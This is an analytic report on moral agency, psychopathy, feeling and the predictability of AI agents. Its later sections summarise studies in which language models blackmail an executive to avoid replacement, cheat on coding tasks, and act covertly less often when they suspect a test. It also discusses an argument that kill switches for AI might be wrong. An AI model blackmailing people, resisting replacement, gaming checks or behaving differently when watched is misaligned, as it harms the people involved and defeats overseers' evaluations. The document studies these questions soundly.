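- *Nobody measured how much the men cared* about the people in the dilemmas. The other offenders had committed similar crimes, including murder, so the crimes alone can't show a lack of concern peculiar to psychopaths.

The wording of the question may well matter. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that, among 102 students, psychopathic traits predicted what they said they would do in dilemmas but not what they judged acceptable. This fits the idea of judgement without concern better than the Dutch results do, since the Dutch offenders didn't differ even in their choices. But students who score high on a questionnaire are very different from patients in a forensic hospital.

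*Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a later meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues that found a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements, which a study of 14 psychopaths could easily miss. It also reports that different components of psychopathy predict opposite decisions, so their effects could cancel out in a total score.

Ordinary dilemmas can also hide a difference, because people accept a harmful act for different reasons. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews research with a model that separates three influences: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for doing nothing (I). In a dilemma where a norm forbids the act but the act saves more lives, the model's probability that someone accepts it is

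P = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Suppose one person has C = 0.3, N = 0.4 and I = 0.5. She accepts the act with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 51%. A second person has C = 0.1, N = 0.1 and I = 0.4, and he accepts it with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 59%. He looks more concerned with saving lives, although both the consequences and the norm matter less to him.

In this research, people with high psychopathy scores are consistently less sensitive to norms in both their judgements and their decisions. In some studies they are also less sensitive to consequences. Most participants were online workers or students, so the findings don't transfer directly to offenders. But the findings suggest that "knows right from wrong but doesn't care" is too simple a description of psychopathy, because someone who cares less about a norm may also judge breaches of it less harshly.

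The research therefore gives fairly good reason to reject the claim that psychopaths cannot tell right from wrong, but much weaker reason to think that they are amoralists. To refute internalism, researchers would need to find rational people whose sincere moral judgements do not motivate them at all, and a weak motive is hard to distinguish from none. Psychopaths also feel pleasure, pain and anger, so studying them cannot show what an agent with no feelings would be like.

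### Whether a moral agent has to feel

Sentimentalists think that morality depends on feelings such as sympathy, guilt and approval. Hume, the most famous of them, argued that beliefs alone could not move anybody to act morally. Véliz describes her own position as Humean. She imagines *moral zombies*, creatures that behave exactly as people do, donating to charity and apologising for insults, but have no experiences. Her argument that they could not be moral agents runs roughly as follows:

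1. An entity that feels nothing cannot value anything.
2. An entity that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
3. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
4. Therefore, an entity that feels nothing cannot be a moral agent.

Suppose a robot sees a man struggling with his shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz argues that the man's struggle is an instruction to the robot rather than a reason to help, because the robot has no desire to relieve his aching arms and doesn't know how they feel. In Véliz's view, an agent must know what *some* pleasure and pain are like, though it need not have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour. Without any such experience, an agent's values are only "items on a list", perhaps with numbers for their importance.

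The philosopher Jen Semler, whose doctoral thesis Véliz co-supervised, disagrees. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) considers whether philosophers could help to build a robot that is a moral agent but has no experiences. She accepts that information in the robot would have to be available for memory and reasoning, which some philosophers call access consciousness, but she denies that there would have to be anything it is *like* to be the robot. The table sets out her argument for four capacities she considers necessary for moral agency.

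| Capacity | Why it might need feeling | Semler's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Acting intentionally | We often feel our desires | A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting it |
| Having moral concepts | Part of the concept of pain is how pain feels | We also have a concept of other people's pain, which is enough to know what we owe them |
| Responding to moral reasons | People feel the pull of a reason | People sometimes follow a reason against the pull of their feelings |
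| Moral understanding | Empathy shows us what harm is like | A man can understand why betrayal is wrong before anyone has betrayed him |

Semler also discusses an analogy from Raffaele Rodogno, who thinks that nobody can fully grasp "morally wrong" without moral emotions. Rodogno compares someone who lacks them to a blind woman with a device that identifies colours. She can sort objects into red and blue, but he thinks she can't grasp why blue is calming, because that depends on how blue looks. Semler replies that she could learn that blue calms people, and even how it affects the brain. It seems too strict to say that she has no concept of blue.

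Semler points out that most philosophers reject the idea that people act only to get pleasant feelings. If a person can help a stranger for the stranger's sake, regardless of how she will feel afterwards, her motive doesn't seem to be a feeling she hopes to have. An agent without consciousness might even have more desires for other people's welfare than for its own, since satisfying its own would never feel good.

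One of Semler's examples conflicts with Arpaly's account of credit. In it, an agent believes helping a stranger is right, desires to do what is right, and helps. For Arpaly and Markovits, credit depends on whether the agent responds to the stranger's need. Semler could easily repair the example by giving the agent a desire for the stranger to be well, which she thinks it could have.

Both sides of this debate rely on a step that their opponents can reasonably reject. Véliz supports her case with algorithms that can't question their goals, such as a killer robot that will never become a pacifist. But a moral zombie, which behaves exactly as people do but feels nothing, would sometimes become a pacifist, so these examples can't show that the lack of feeling is what prevents an algorithm from being moral. She also argues that nothing moves zombies and that their goals aren't really their own.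 But something does cause zombies to act, so nothing "moves" them only in the sense that they aren't moved by felt experience, and relying on that sense assumes that unfelt motives don't count.

The people in Semler's examples are all conscious. They lack a particular feeling at a particular moment, which doesn't show that an agent could lack all feelings all the time. Unfelt desires might count as desires only because they belong to a mind that feels other things. Semler admits that her claim is partly speculative, because nothing that exists today has moral understanding without consciousness. But she thinks her opponents have to explain why a small amount of experience would make such a difference.

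That seems fair, and nobody appears to have given a fully convincing explanation. The most likely one is that someone who has never felt anything doesn't know what is bad about pain. She may know that people avoid it, scream and ask for it to stop, but a person could know that people in an unfamiliar culture react the same way to hiccups and still wonder how much hiccups matter. But this would be a gap in understanding, and an agent with that gap could still be motivated to stop people's pain.

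Véliz also worries that companies will escape blame if people treat algorithms as moral agents. This is a good reason to keep holding developers responsible, but it isn't evidence about what moral agency requires. Developers could be partly responsible for a system even if it were a moral agent, just as parents are partly responsible for how they raise a child who becomes one. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) prefer to set the theoretical dispute aside and ask directly how far to include machines in practices such as praise and blame.

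### Filling the role of a moral judgement

If feelings aren't necessary, something else has to make a state of a machine a moral motive. One suggestion is that the state's *role* does this. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit defended a view of this kind, moral functionalism, in *Moral Functionalism and Moral Motivation* (1995). They start from people's shared beliefs about right, wrong, fairness and so on, which they call folk morality, in its mature form. Suppose somebody writes all of it down as one long statement:

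T(right, wrong, fair, …)

Replacing the moral words with blanks gives T(x, y, z, …). On this view, rightness is whatever property fits the first blank, just as the tenant of flat 6 is whoever has the lease and the key. T has three kinds of connections, and a verdict classifier has only some of them.

| Connection | Example | Does a verdict classifier have it? |
|---|---|---|
| From facts to moral judgements | "She lied to get the money" supports "she acted wrongly" | Yes, for cases like those in its training data |
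| Among moral judgements | "He had a right to it" supports "taking it was unfair" | Hardly, since it usually labels each case separately |
| From moral judgements to motivation | "Keeping it would be wrong" normally comes with some desire to return it | No, unless a developer connects it to an agent |

Delphi is weak on the second kind of connection, as its contradictory answers about tradition showed, and it did nothing with its verdicts. So on Jackson and Pettit's view, a classifier can pick out many of the acts people call wrong without being in the state people are in when they judge an act wrong.

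Moral functionalism is a theory of what moral terms mean, so it doesn't by itself imply that a machine could have motives. That conclusion also requires functionalism about the mind, on which any state that functions as a desire is a desire. Pettit has also described desire this way, and Semler quotes him as defining it "by function, not by the presence of any particular feeling".

Jackson and Pettit hold that connections between facts and moral judgements help to fix what moral words mean. Nick Zangwill objected in *Against Analytic Moral Functionalism* (2000) that their examples of these connections were substantive moral claims, which a person could deny without misunderstanding the words. A slaveholder who denied that all human beings have equal standing knew what "wrong" meant, which is why an abolitionist could disagree with him. If equal standing were part of the meaning, his mistake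 would have been about language.

Jackson and Pettit can reply that the meaning comes from *mature* folk morality, which the slaveholder had not reached. This helps only if people's views would roughly converge after enough discussion, and nobody knows whether they would.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a related problem with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth, a planet much like ours where people also use "right" to guide conduct and settle disputes. The property that fits the role of "right" concerns good consequences on Earth but duties on Twin Earth, perhaps because people there are more prone to guilt. An Earthling says that diverting the trolley is right, and a Twin Earthling says it isn't. If a word's role fixes its meaning, they are talking about different properties and both may be correct. Horgan and Timmons thought the two speakers plainly disagree, and concluded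 that the role of "right" can't fix its meaning.

A modest version of this case arises in machine learning. Two classifiers trained in different countries may give opposite labels to the same act, and each may be accurate about its own population. The labels need not conflict, since they describe different populations, but people in the two countries who held those verdicts would disagree, because each would be trying to settle what to do. This supports Horgan and Timmons on one point: a pattern of labels isn't enough for a moral judgement, and the connection to conduct matters a good deal.

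Some philosophers of AI use "functionalism" for a less demanding view. Behdadi and Munthe describe a version by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who argued for a "mind-less morality". In their view, an agent has to interact with its environment, be able to change without direct outside influence, and adapt how it changes to what it encounters. A classifier whose weights no longer change would probably fail the last two conditions. A program that meets all three might still have nothing like a desire to help anybody.

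A functionalist need not think that today's machines are moral agents. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) assesses language models and reinforcement learning systems on functionalist terms. She concludes that they lack mental states, and therefore can't act intentionally, and that they have only minimal moral competence.

### Do language models act on their judgements?

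Language models can now send emails and run programs, so researchers can compare what the models write about ethics with what they do. Kilov and colleagues cite research suggesting that models discuss moral concepts better than they apply them in decisions. They add that the ability to apply these concepts may be latent, in which case better training or prompting could bring it out.

Many studies of this gap compare one kind of text with another. Shen, Clark and Mitra, in *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), asked models how much they agreed with 56 values in settings that combined 12 countries with 11 topics. The models then chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it, and their choices often did not match the values they had endorsed. But the "actions" were written descriptions, so the test is closer to asking a person two questions than to watching what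 she does. The same applies to the models' statements that they would report a friend's crime.

Researchers at Anthropic came closer to observing conduct in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account in a simulated firm. In one scenario, the model could read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs in one version of the test. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then sent the threat. Explicit instructions not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't stop it.

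These runs don't show that the models were amoralists, though they resemble the popular picture of the psychopath. An internalist could say that "this is unethical" was only a prediction of what people would say, or that it was a real judgement that motivated the model too weakly to prevent the blackmail. Researchers could test this by suppressing the model's internal representation of wrongness and running the scenario again. If blackmail rose from 60% of runs to 80%, say, the representation had been making blackmail less likely. If nothing changed, the sentence about ethics probably had no influence on what the model did.

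The scenario was also artificial and left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. A model might have treated it as a story in which blackmail was the obvious next event. However, when the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive much more often in runs where it concluded the situation was real.

### Emotion inside a model

Anthropic researchers also studied whether representations of emotion affect a model's conduct, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt particular emotions, and recorded the model's internal activity. This gave them a characteristic pattern, v, for each emotion. They could then strengthen an emotion while the model worked by adding some of its pattern to the model's internal state, h:

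h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. Adding the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to blackmail somebody in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly. Adding the pattern for calm made both less likely. Sometimes the model cheated more while its written reasoning remained composed, so the tone of its reasoning didn't reliably show what was affecting it.

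This is experimental evidence that the pattern influences conduct, because the researchers changed the pattern and then observed the conduct. It suggests that a trained system can have states that serve some of the functions that emotions serve in people. The researchers call these states "functional emotions", and say that their existence doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

The patterns came from stories, and a model trained on text about many desperate people has learned what such people tend to do. Its pattern for desperation may be that knowledge, which then influences what the model does next. A blackmail victim would be affected in the same way whether or not the model felt desperate.

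Desperation isn't a moral emotion either, and in these tests it made conduct worse. Evidence about moral motivation would have to come from a state more like sympathy. Researchers could look for a pattern that becomes active when another person is in trouble, suppress it, and see whether the model stops helping in cases where helping gains it nothing. If it did, the pattern would serve part of the function of concern for that person. On Semler's account, such a state could be a moral motive if the model also had the other capacities she lists. On Véliz's account, it could be one only if the model could feel pleasure or pain, which this experiment would not test.

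## What separates predicting an agent from counting on it to act well?

People can often predict what an agent will do without knowing what it feels, if it feels anything. A shop owner may be sure that one cashier will steal from the till whenever he is alone with it, and just as sure that another never will. Both predictions may be accurate, but she would leave only the second cashier in charge of the shop.

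There are no standard terms for this difference. This report uses *epistemic predictability* for how accurately an observer can forecast an agent's acts from evidence. It uses *moral predictability* for how far others can count on an agent to act rightly, even in new cases, because the agent responds to what makes acts right. The thieving cashier's epistemic predictability is high, but his or her moral predictability is very low.

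According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character*, ancient Greek philosophers thought that only a good person can work out "with regularity and reliability" what to do in frightening situations. This regularity isn't the same as habit, because a courageous soldier holds his position in one battle and retreats in another. Someone who only counted how often he held it might find him erratic.

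### Hume, Kant, Mill and Bradley on forecasting conduct

Hume called the evidence we use to predict people "moral evidence", by which he meant evidence about human character and motives, not about right and wrong. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he describes a prisoner who wants to escape but has nothing to bribe the jailer with. The prisoner sees that the jailer is as much an obstacle as the walls, and decides to work on the walls. Hume thought the prisoner's inferences about the jailer and the walls were of the same kind, since both rely on what has regularly happened before.

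Two of Hume's other examples show that moral evidence can support forecasts of good and bad conduct equally well. He is certain that an honest and wealthy friend who visits him won't stab him to steal his silver inkstand, and that a man who leaves a purse full of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross won't find it untouched an hour later. To make either forecast, Hume needs to know what people are like but doesn't need to approve of them.

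Kant argues in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that if we knew every motive a person has and every circumstance that affects him, we could calculate his future conduct as certainly as an eclipse and still maintain that he acts freely. His reason is that the calculation covers only how the person appears in experience, not what he is in himself. Many philosophers reject that reasoning, but they can accept the more modest point that predicting a man's lie doesn't excuse it.

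John Stuart Mill agreed that predictability doesn't threaten freedom, but for a less mysterious reason. In Book VI of *A System of Logic* (1843), he argues that anyone who knew a person's character and motives, and everything else acting on him, could infer what he would do. He adds that we don't feel less free when our close friends are sure how we will act, and that we may even resent their doubt. For example, asking an old friend "You won't read my diary while I'm out, will you?" would probably insult her.

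In *Ethical Studies* (1876), F. H. Bradley asked why people welcome some predictions of their conduct and dislike others. He described an ordinary man who is happy for friends to say they knew he would act honestly, because they are relying on his character. The same man would be disturbed if somebody could have worked out his whole life before he was born, from facts about his ancestors and surroundings, because that would seem to leave nothing for him to contribute.

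The person with the diary would presumably also dislike a prediction that the lock will stop her from reading it. That prediction may be as accurate as her friend's confidence in her, but it gives her no credit because it would be equally true of a thief.

### Expecting that someone will act, and expecting it of them

The verb "expect" covers both forecasts and demands. A father may expect *that* his son will come home after midnight, as he does every Saturday, and expect *of* him that he come home by eleven. If the son is late again, the father has no reason to be surprised, since his forecast was correct, but he may well be angry that his demand went unmet.

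P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) explains why the anger matters. When we take part in a relationship with somebody, we are open to feelings such as resentment and gratitude. If we instead take what Strawson calls the "objective" attitude, we see the person as something to manage, treat or train, as a doctor sometimes has to. R. Jay Wallace used this idea to define a demand in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994). On his account, holding someone to an expectation means being susceptible to resentment, indignation or guilt if they violate it, or at least thinking that such a feeling would be appropriate.

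The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker pointed out in *Moral Repair* (2006) that we can expect something of people without predicting that they will do it. Victims of a corrupt police force may have no hope of fair treatment and still demand it. If we could demand only what we predicted people would do, an official could escape an obligation by violating it often enough.

Philosophers distinguish trust from reliance in a similar way. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argues that trusting somebody means depending on their goodwill. Her example of reliance without trust is Kant's daily walk, which was so punctual that his neighbours could set their clocks by it. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because they were relying only on his habits.

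Richard Holton, in *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), described trust as reliance combined with Strawson's participant attitude. He thought people can sometimes decide to trust someone without first believing that the person will prove trustworthy. In one of his examples, a shopkeeper learns that a new employee has a conviction for petty theft but can still decide to trust him with the till, perhaps because she thinks he deserves a chance. A forecaster can't choose a prediction for that reason, because being generous doesn't make a forecast more accurate.

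Most people rely on machines without trusting them in this sense. A passenger in a lift counts on it to stop at her floor. If it gets stuck, she may be furious with the maintenance company, but it would be odd for her to feel let down by the lift. The distinction between reliance and trust is less clear with chatbots, because people converse with them and may start to treat them as participants. Whether this is appropriate depends partly on whether the system could have anything like goodwill.

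### Right acts and correct forecasts

Let E be the share of an agent's acts that an observer forecasts correctly, and M the share of those acts that are right. Suppose a habitual cheat plays a hundred games of cards and plays five of them fairly, so M = 0.05. An observer who always forecasts cheating will have E = 0.95. If she notices that he usually plays fairly when the owner of the club is watching, she might foresee four of the five fair games as well, which raises E to 0.99. M is still 0.05, so she can't count on him to play fairly even though she can predict him almost perfectly.

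Suppose that only one act is right in each case, and that the observer knows which one it is and always predicts it. She will be correct exactly when the agent acts rightly, so E = M. If the agent acts rightly 98% of the time, she can predict 98% of its acts without having studied it. A high M therefore lets an observer who knows what is right achieve a high E, but a high E does not guarantee a high M, as the cheat shows.

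| Agent | M | Observer's forecast | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual cheat | 0.05 | He cheats, except when he sees the owner | 0.99 |
| Erratic wrongdoer with one right option and nine wrong ones | 0.05 | Any one of the wrong options | about 0.11 |
| Honest player | 0.98 | She plays fairly | 0.98 |
| Donor choosing at random between two equally good charities | 1.00 | Either one of the charities | 0.50 |

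An erratic wrongdoer is hard to predict because an observer can know that he will do something wrong without knowing which wrong thing he will do. If he acts wrongly 95% of the time and chooses at random among nine wrong options, he picks each one about 11% of the time. Aristotle quotes a line of verse to this effect in the *Nicomachean Ethics*: people are good in one way but bad in many.

The donor is an exception to the rule that E = M, since she always acts rightly but the observer can predict which charity she will choose only half the time. If the observer predicts only that the donor will give to a good charity, the prediction is right every time. Moral predictability often takes this form. For example, a patient can count on a good doctor to tell him the truth about a diagnosis without being able to guess her exact words.

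The observer also has to know what is right, and she may not. Suppose there are two options in each case, she picks out the right one 90% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. Her forecasts come true when both of them are right or both are wrong. If M = 0.95, then

E = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

A good agent will therefore seem less predictable to people with mistaken moral views. Huckleberry Finn's neighbours, for example, would have predicted that a decent boy would turn Jim in.

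M counts right acts regardless of the reasons for them, so it can't measure moral predictability by itself. The finder who returned wallets only to protect his reputation had almost the same M as the honest one when nearly every case had a witness. Reasons matter because they affect which changes in circumstances would change the act. A finder who returns a wallet because its owner has a claim to it will probably return it on an empty street too. Moral predictability is different from credit for a single act, which Markovits's rescuer earned even though nobody could have counted on him if his dog had also been in danger.

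People sometimes conflate epistemic and moral predictability when they judge character. In six studies with 2,646 participants, the psychologist A. C. Walker and colleagues (2020) compared judgments of wrongdoers whose reasons made sense with judgments of those whose reasons didn't. Participants rated someone who committed an assault for an unintelligible reason as less predictable and less moral than someone who committed both the same assault and a theft for a familiar bad reason.

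Participants may have reasonably treated the unintelligible assault as a sign that the attacker would be dangerous in more situations. A man who attacks people to rob them is likely to leave someone alone if she has nothing worth stealing, while nobody can tell whom the other attacker will choose next. But the studies suggest that a predictable machine could get a better moral reputation than its conduct deserves.

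### What a record shows about new cases

An observer usually has a record of what an agent did in some situations and wants to know what it will do in others. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how far such a record can support forecasts when conditions are favourable. In the paper's basic case, the observer knows the agent's goal and the results of every decision the agent can make in one setting. The agent's internal model of the world is correct about those results, and the agent always chooses the decision that the model ranks highest.

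Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knew everything a person would do but couldn't infer her goal. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments to help as many patients as possible. Treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%, so the system prefers B. A hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to a value that only 40% of the earlier patients had.

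At least two internal models fit all the evidence so far, and they rank the treatments differently for the new patients:

| Expected share of good results | Treatment A | Treatment B | System chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients, either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The two models make the same predictions for patients who already had the new blood pressure, because the record includes them. Their predictions differ on how the other 60% would respond if a drug changed their blood pressure, which nobody has observed. Data from more patients of the original kind wouldn't help us choose between the models, since both would fit it equally well.

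Bellot and colleagues also prove when an observer can rule a decision out. In the simplest version, with the two treatments and no further information about a patient, she can be sure that the system won't choose A if

P(B works and v) + P(A fails and v) > 1

Here v is the new blood pressure. The first term is the share of all earlier patients who would have v and a good result if they got treatment B, and the second is the share who would have v and a bad result if they got A. In the example these are 0.4 and 0.2, so the sum is 0.6, and the observer can't rule anything out when the sum is below 1. Neither term can be larger than the share of patients who had v, so the sum is always below 1 if fewer than half of them had it. If 90% had v and the terms were 0.8 and 0.6, the sum would be 1.4 and she could rule out A.

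Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new situation if an observer can exclude at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if she can exclude all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety when the excluded decision is the dangerous one. It is also closer than strong predictability to what people usually want from a moral agent. A parent doesn't need to know which game the babysitter will play, as long as she can rule out the babysitter leaving the children alone.

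The proofs assume that the observer can see only the system's behaviour. If she could examine its internal model, she would know which of the two rows applies, and Bellot and colleagues see this as a reason for researchers to work on designing and inferring such models. They also show that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system expects its own decisions to be fair or harmful. Real systems may be harder to predict than those in the proofs, because they don't always choose the option their internal models rank highest.

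### Agents that recognise a test

The medical system would at least treat a patient the same way whether or not anyone was evaluating it. A language model may behave differently when tested, because tests often look different from ordinary use and the model can detect the difference. Its test record may then resemble the reputation-seeker's record from cases where someone was watching.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained two OpenAI models to reason about rules against covert acts, such as secretly breaking instructions or hiding relevant information. In tests, o3's rate of covert acts fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert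 acts less common. The 0.4% rate therefore isn't enough to predict how o3 would behave when it didn't suspect a test.

In an invented example, two models each act covertly in 0.4% of their tests. The first recognises 90% of its tests and never acts covertly in those, so it acts covertly in 0.4% / 0.1 = 4% of the tests it doesn't recognise. The second recognises none of its tests, so its rate in unrecognised tests is 0.4%. The first model is therefore ten times as likely as the second to act covertly when it takes the situation to be real.

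In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 55% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real and under 7% of runs where it concluded that it was in a test. This doesn't prove that the conclusion changed the behaviour, since something else in a run could have affected both. Anthropic's researchers later tried a more direct method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they suppressed internal representations related to recognising a test, misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases (Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, 2025).

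Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, saw no flagrant misconduct in preliminary tests. But Apollo also saw so much awareness of testing that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

None of this shows that the models behave well *in order to* pass. A model might have learned in training to be cautious in certain kinds of situation, without any plan to deceive its testers. The motive makes little difference to a forecaster, who still has to use a record from one kind of situation to predict behaviour in another.

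### Arvan's trilemma

The philosopher Marcus Arvan doubts that people could safely count on a moral machine, however it was built. In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (2022), he divides machines with general intelligence like ours or greater into three types and argues that each has a serious problem that nobody knows how to solve.

*Inhuman* agents learn or follow moral rules without anything like a human understanding of them. Arvan's main example is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for a machine that learns human preferences from people's behaviour and aims only to satisfy them. Because some people want others to suffer, Russell adds that the machine should ignore such preferences. Arvan asks how it would identify them. If a programmer defined them as preferences for acts that make people scream or weep, the machine might free violent criminals,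 try to stop the Allies from landing in Normandy, and prevent parents from sending a badly behaved child to her room.

Developers could correct these mistakes by having people score the machine's decisions. Arvan replies that good scores might show only that the machine behaves well where people score it. He compares it to a child who behaves well at home and at school but might not after leaving for college.

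*Better-Human* agents understand morality somewhat as people do, but without faults such as selfishness and weakness of will. Arvan worries that removing these faults could make other faults worse. His example is Thanos, a film villain who kills half of all living things so that the rest can live sustainably. Thanos is neither selfish nor weak-willed, and his victims would have been much safer if he were. Similarly, Huck Finn believed he ought to turn Jim in and thought himself weak for not doing it, but correcting that weakness would have sent Jim back to slavery.

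People also disagree about what a better human would be like. Some philosophers think a good person gives everyone's interests equal weight, and others think this would make her a bad friend or parent. The two groups would assign different values of M to the same machine.

*Human-Like* agents have a psychology much like ours, including its temptations. Such a machine might be far more capable than any person, and few people would want to live alongside one that was selfish and could outwit every government. It would also plausibly be conscious and deserve rights, so controlling it with a kill switch might be seriously wrong. Arvan calls this the "New Control Problem", in which people and machines would each have to exert only a just amount of control over the other. Following Hume and John Rawls, he thinks justice is realistic only between parties with roughly similar powers, and he expects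 that to be very hard to arrange.

Arvan says his arguments about inhuman agents don't prove that such machines are uncontrollable. Several of those arguments depend on films or on machines that pursue a single goal at any cost. Current language models aren't built like that, and in Lazar's experiments they picked out much the same moral considerations whether or not a case was cluttered. The comparison with the child who leaves for college is harder to answer, because it applies to any system tested only under restricted conditions.

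The second part of the trilemma seems weaker. Thanos is dangerous because he is certain of a terrible principle, and a designer could try to remove selfishness without adding certainty. Arvan could rightly reply that people also disagree about how much a good agent should doubt itself, but they disagree much less about whether an agent should kill half of all living things because of a theory.

### Is reliable behaviour enough?

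Perhaps people need machines only to behave well, not to understand morality or care about anyone. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, assumes that language models have no moral understanding and asks whether they can still "reliably approximate" how a human moral agent would act. Brophy thinks a model that can do this is fit for morally important roles if people can also correct it and it gives them satisfactory explanations. His running example is a driverless public bus. Its passengers want it to stop for a child in the road, and probably don't mind whether it cares about her.

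Moral philosophy offers some support for this. *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* explains that Julia Driver once defended the view that virtues are dispositions that systematically produce good consequences, whatever the motives behind them. On that view, even a person's kindness doesn't require kind intentions. *Do others mind?* similarly rejects the claim that only entities with internal mental states can be moral agents.

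Brophy thinks strict predictability would make a system too rigid when values conflict, so he doesn't require a high E in every case. He proposes "broad predictability" instead, under which a system's outputs may vary as long as they agree with widely accepted moral principles. The donor with two good charities would pass this test. A machine that returned people to slavery in South Carolina in 1860 would also pass if only the survey respondents' acceptance counted. Brophy has other criteria that might rule out such a machine, including one he calls moral imagination. A system can't satisfy these just by agreeing with what people accept.

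A more practical difficulty is that "reliably" covers cases nobody has tested. Suppose a bus makes no serious mistakes in n independent tests. Its true rate of serious mistakes, p, could still be above zero. The highest rate that would give it at least a 5% chance of such a clean record satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a serious mistake, the company can be fairly confident that the rate of such mistakes is below 0.1%. If its fleet makes 100,000 comparable decisions a day, that still allows up to 100 serious mistakes daily. The calculation holds only if conditions on the streets resemble those in the tests.

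Passengers count on lifts without worrying about any of this, partly because engineers know why lifts work and partly because little unexpected happens in a lift shaft. A company could similarly limit surprises by keeping its bus on one familiar route. But it can't list in advance every situation that a system giving advice on any topic will face, so it needs some reason to think that the system's good behaviour will carry over to new ones. Evidence that the system responds to what matters morally would be such a reason, so even someone who cares only about results has some use for evidence about what produces them.

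Brophy accepts that current tools can't give rigorous guarantees of moral competence, and he relies partly on a system's explanations. He knows these may not describe what produced the output, but thinks a sound explanation can still have value. *Artificial Moral Cognition* also allows an artificial agent to justify its acts by rationalising them afterwards. This is reasonable if the purpose is to let a passenger see and dispute the grounds for a decision. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) suggests asking an agent for its justification to judge whether it is moral. Rationalisations work less well for this purpose, because an explanation that played no part in one decision is poor evidence about the next.

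Nobody can prove that a person will always act well. Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-up Learning Frameworks*, argue for judging machines by the same standards as people rather than demanding that they always act ethically. This seems fair, but people may be less reliable than the comparison implies. Vranas (2009), in *Against Moral Character Evaluations*, argues that most people are "fragmented": they would behave admirably in many situations and deplorably in many others. He concludes that we are almost never justified in calling a particular person good, bad or anything in between.

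To see how the argument works, suppose that nine people in ten are fragmented and the tenth is reliably good. A colleague has behaved well in every situation you have seen, which a reliably good person would certainly do and a fragmented one would do 80% of the time. The probability that she is fragmented is then

(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 88%

It was 90% before you had met her. Ordinary good behaviour is weak evidence because ordinary situations seldom bring out the worst in people.

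You can still lend your colleague money. To count on her to repay it, you need a view about how she treats loans, not about how she would behave in a war. People can rely on machines in the same limited way, one kind of task at a time.

Machines that run the same model are more likely than people to fail together. If each of a thousand bus drivers has a different blind spot, an unusual situation will probably lead only a few of them to make mistakes. A thousand self-driving buses with the same model share its blind spots, so a situation that one mishandles could cause all of them to fail at once.
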